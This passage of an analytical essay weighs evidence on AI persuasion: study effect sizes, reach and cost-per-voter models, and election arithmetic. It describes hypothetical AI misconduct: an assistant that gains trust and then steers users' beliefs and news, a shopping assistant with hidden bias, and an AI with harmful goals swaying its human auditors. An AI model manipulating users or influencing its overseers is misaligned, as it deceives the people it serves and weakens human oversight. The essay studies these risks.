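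A gap of that size would decide almost any election, but persuaders cannot count on it. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the result of the next similar study is likely to fall. These intervals included negative values, so the version that is better on average may well do worse next time. The intervals still included negative values when the researchers allowed for several conditions that might favour one version.

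O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that two versions of a message can both be very persuasive and differ little from each other, so the review does not show that messages are weak. A narrow range among human messages also does not show how much better a machine could do. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders within the same group differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, yet the AI reached 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the elite debaters.

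Messages differ far more in audience size than in persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* notes that the most widely seen online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose one video persuades 2% of its 1,000 viewers and another persuades 1% of its 100,000 viewers. The second wins over 1,000 people and the first only 20, even though the first is twice as persuasive.

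Attention is limited, so producing more content does not automatically enlarge the audience. Simon and Altay call this the main bottleneck for AI-generated misinformation. The internet already holds plenty of false stories that hardly anyone reads, and those who do read them have usually sought them out. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that most people will keep following little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale.

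### Evolved wariness

Human nature may also limit persuasion. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes argues that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to get people to act against their interests. Barnes adds that past attempts to develop extreme forms of manipulation, such as the secret CIA programme MKUltra, had little success, but doubts that MKUltra was well run.

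Some evidence on how people judge information fits this view. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news and are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. Other research shows that people give their own beliefs more weight than what others tell them, even when they have no reason to think they know better.

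But Barnes concludes only that people should not easily change important behaviour after a short interaction with someone they distrust. This doesn't apply to minor choices, such as picking a free e-book, or to an assistant that someone has come to trust through a year of daily use.

People may also judge sources better than they judge claims. In the AI contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. Purdue persuaded doctors with a false claim about addiction, partly because the claim came from physicians and medical organisations they trusted.

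### What a larger effect would amount to

The contest gives a first measure of how much more persuasive than humans an AI can be. The AI changed opinions 2.7 times as much as ordinary online workers did and 1.6 times as much as elite debaters did. It also raised about three times as much in donations as professional canvassers did.

Multiplying a very small effect by these numbers still gives a small effect. Late personal contact in a general election would move the people it reached by 0.9 to 1.6 points instead of 0.58. The median grocery brand would get back 22 to 38 cents of each extra dollar it spent on television advertising, instead of 14 cents. eBay, which got back 37 cents per dollar, would just break even at the top of the range.

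Even these figures may be too high, because the AI lost its lead when the researchers restricted it to human speed and length. A 30-second commercial or a leaflet similarly restricts every persuader, so an AI writing one might do little better than a good human copywriter, except by testing many more versions.

Future models could have a larger lead. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%. Making models bigger seems less promising. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models and found that each increase in size added less persuasiveness than the one before.

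Reach matters as much as the size of the effect. Suppose a tenth of an electorate has one conversation with a chatbot that moves opinion by 12.9 points. The average shift across the electorate is 1.3 points. Five to ten months later, the effect on those who had the conversation has shrunk to 1.9 points, and the average shift to 0.2. For the average shift to still be 1.3 points by then, the chatbot would have had to talk to 68% of the electorate.

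A shift of 1.3 points in agreement could change many votes if many people were close to undecided, or almost none if most were firmly on one side.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) presents a cost model that includes both reach and persuasiveness. The model starts from a December 2024 experiment on support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Some participants talked to a chatbot, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

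The model then calculates

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / (lasting effect × share of the effect that survives outside a survey)

To find people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers tested ads on Meta's platforms, similar ads that offered $1 for a conversation, and recruitment through the survey website Prolific.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Share of effect assumed to survive | Cost per persuaded voter |
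|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have very little effect and experts tend to overestimate it. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, although people who came from Meta engaged less with it than the paid participants on Prolific.

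If the model's other numbers stay the same, persuading one voter by video costs $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. That is about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. Video is cheaper than every chatbot method if more than about 2% of the effect survives.

Real election results suggest a figure in between. Each viewing of a presidential ad had about 70 times as much effect in surveys as on actual votes. If the immediate 13-point effect of a video about college fees shrank by the same factor, the video would cost about $27 per voter. This is only a rough guide because the comparison combines different elections.

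In the model, a more persuasive message can also lose its advantage if it reaches too few people. Under the model's assumptions, a conversation persuades 5 people in 100 and a YouTube ad persuades 5 in 10,000. But of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. For every 10,000 people who saw each ad, the chatbot would therefore persuade 4.4 and the video 5.

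At that rate, showing the Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Prolific, the cheapest method, had only about 110,000 active American users, so it could persuade at most 5,500. A political campaign might get fewer replies than these Meta ads, because a university ran them and people tend to trust universities more.

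Newer chatbots did better in the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, with about 1.5 to 2.3 times the immediate effect of a short video. If that advantage lasted, persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $21 to $49 according to the cost model. But the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation, and the cost model counts anyone who changes their opinion on one policy as a persuaded voter.

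### Whether people would talk to a campaign's AI

People might refuse to talk to a political chatbot because they object to the idea. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to think of an issue they cared about, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

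On a seven-point scale, participants rated the chatbot 0.58 points less acceptable than the human in the United States and 0.55 points less in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and expected to avoid its campaigns more in future. But they were just as willing to take part in the conversation. Using AI may therefore harm a campaign's reputation more than it reduces the number of people who reply, although nobody in this experiment had to decide whether to talk to a chatbot.

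Knowing that a message comes from an AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, in which messages about public policy changed opinions by nearly 10 percentage points whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert. In the college-fees experiment, Chen and colleagues had some chatbots introduce themselves as human and others as AI, and found no difference in their effect.

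An open attempt to persuade increased participants' feeling that their freedom to think for themselves was under threat by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Replacing the human with a chatbot added only 0.19 and 0.27 points. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant for advice may not see any attempt to persuade, so this feeling could be much weaker there.

### More time with each person

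In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. The contest with debaters and canvassers partly supports this, at least for typed conversation. But he also expected some very strange outcomes, and a lead of 5 or 10 points in a survey does not imply those.

Barnes's essay gives a reason why AI persuasion could have larger effects than experiments with short messages suggest. Human persuaders have too little time to talk to everyone individually. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, though this is difficult to measure. An AI no more persuasive than a charismatic spouse could therefore have a large effect if it spent as much time with each of millions of people.

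In one of Barnes's scenarios, people come to rely on an AI assistant because it is usually right about things they can check, so they also trust its advice on things they cannot check and let it choose which news they see. The assistant can influence people without permanently changing their minds in one conversation, as long as they keep coming back before the effect wears off. Barnes gave this a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, compared with 15% for an AI that could win over a suspicious stranger. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up".

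Purdue's regular visits and the lasting effect of Fox News support the idea that repeated contact matters. The Facebook message about voting raised turnout only when it included pictures of friends, which fits Barnes's point about personal relationships.

Repeated conversations could move people further than a single one. If people talked to a persuasive AI once a month, each conversation moved them by 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the total would settle at about 21 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. These estimates are probably too high, because a second conversation on the same subject would include fewer new facts.

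Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on the essay that a change much less exotic than AI companions would already be dangerous. In his scenario, journalists, officials and technology companies use AI to make ordinary propaganda twice as effective, while censorship becomes 100 times cheaper. For illustration, he supposed that each weekly hour of partisan media had moved people 2 percentile points along the political spectrum, and that AI raised this to 4. Somebody who watches five hours a week would then shift by 20 percentile points instead of 10.

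Doubling a very small effect leaves it small, but doubling the effect of years of heavy exposure could matter a great deal. In the contest, AI had about a twofold lead in typed chat. There is much less evidence that AI has doubled the effect of articles or videos, and strategists thought AI-generated ads had made little difference in the 2026 midterms.

An AI that people already use could reach them without paying for their attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The reach calculation assumed that a tenth of the electorate would talk to a campaign's chatbot, but a company that runs a popular assistant could reach a larger share many times a year.

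Most conversations with AI chatbots have nothing to do with politics. Simon and Altay report that only 7% of people in a 2025 survey across many countries got news from generative AI. They also doubt that AI companies would let campaigns put targeted messages into chatbots' answers, since users would probably object and many countries restrict the practice. But they accept that mass persuasion can work when people trust the source, and they expect people to trust AI more as it becomes more accurate.

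### Control of the channel

Rivals limit a persuader only if people can hear them. The shopping assistant and Russia's NTV both had large effects where people had few other sources of information, and neither effect required a message better than a skilled human's.

If both sides in a contest use the same AI, their advantages may cancel out, but the company that supplies it could still favour one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company could decide which positions its models will argue for. Nyhan and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical about AI persuasion, expect some of its greatest political effects to come from governments that build their preferred account of events into the technology.

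Competition can limit this power. Most people still get news from a few established sources, and Simon and Altay argue that a source caught misleading its audience would lose the trust it depends on. Competition protects people less when the bias is hard to notice, as it was for most people who used the persuasive shopping assistant.

### Habits and settled opinions

Habit and existing knowledge are harder for a persuader to overcome than rivals or a lack of time. In the AI contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more. The lead varied from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues, none of which was a choice between two famous candidates.

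The case for a limit is strongest when voters choose between candidates, where chatbots had much smaller effects than on British policy questions. A better persuader would need to find facts that voters did not know and that mattered enough to outweigh their other beliefs about the candidates.

Persuasion is similarly limited for established brands, since no commercial can tell regular customers much about a coffee they already know. An assistant that orders people's groceries might change what they buy without persuading them, by making another brand the default.

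The limit is weaker where people have not yet formed a habit or an opinion, as with new products, unfamiliar candidates and many ballot measures. Human persuaders already have larger effects in these cases. The limit is also weaker for single actions that people are willing to take, such as voting, signing a petition or giving part of a bonus to charity, because the effect does not have to last.

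### Decisions that depend on a few people

The average effect of persuasion can be small even when its effect on the people whose decisions matter most is large. Purdue, for example, needed to convince doctors, not the American public. A persuader could also concentrate on judges, investors or officials, and could then spend hours on each one.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with harmful goals could influence the judgment of its human auditors. Auditors are likely to know more than the average participant in an experiment and to expect manipulation. But their job requires them to pay attention to the AI, so inattention would not protect them as it does most voters.

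A small average shift can change the result of a close election. In the *Nature* study, about one American in 25 changed their stated vote after talking to a chatbot, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. At those rates, if a tenth of Georgia's 5 million voters in 2020 had talked to one side's chatbot a month before the election, about 6,700 people would still have changed their vote on election day. If they had all switched from one candidate to the other, the lead would have changed by about 13,000 votes, slightly more than Biden's margin of 11,779.

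That would have required half a million conversations. If the campaign had texted every voter and only one in 100 had replied, as in the 2026 midterms, the lead would have changed by about 1,300 votes. A rival chatbot could have won some of those back.
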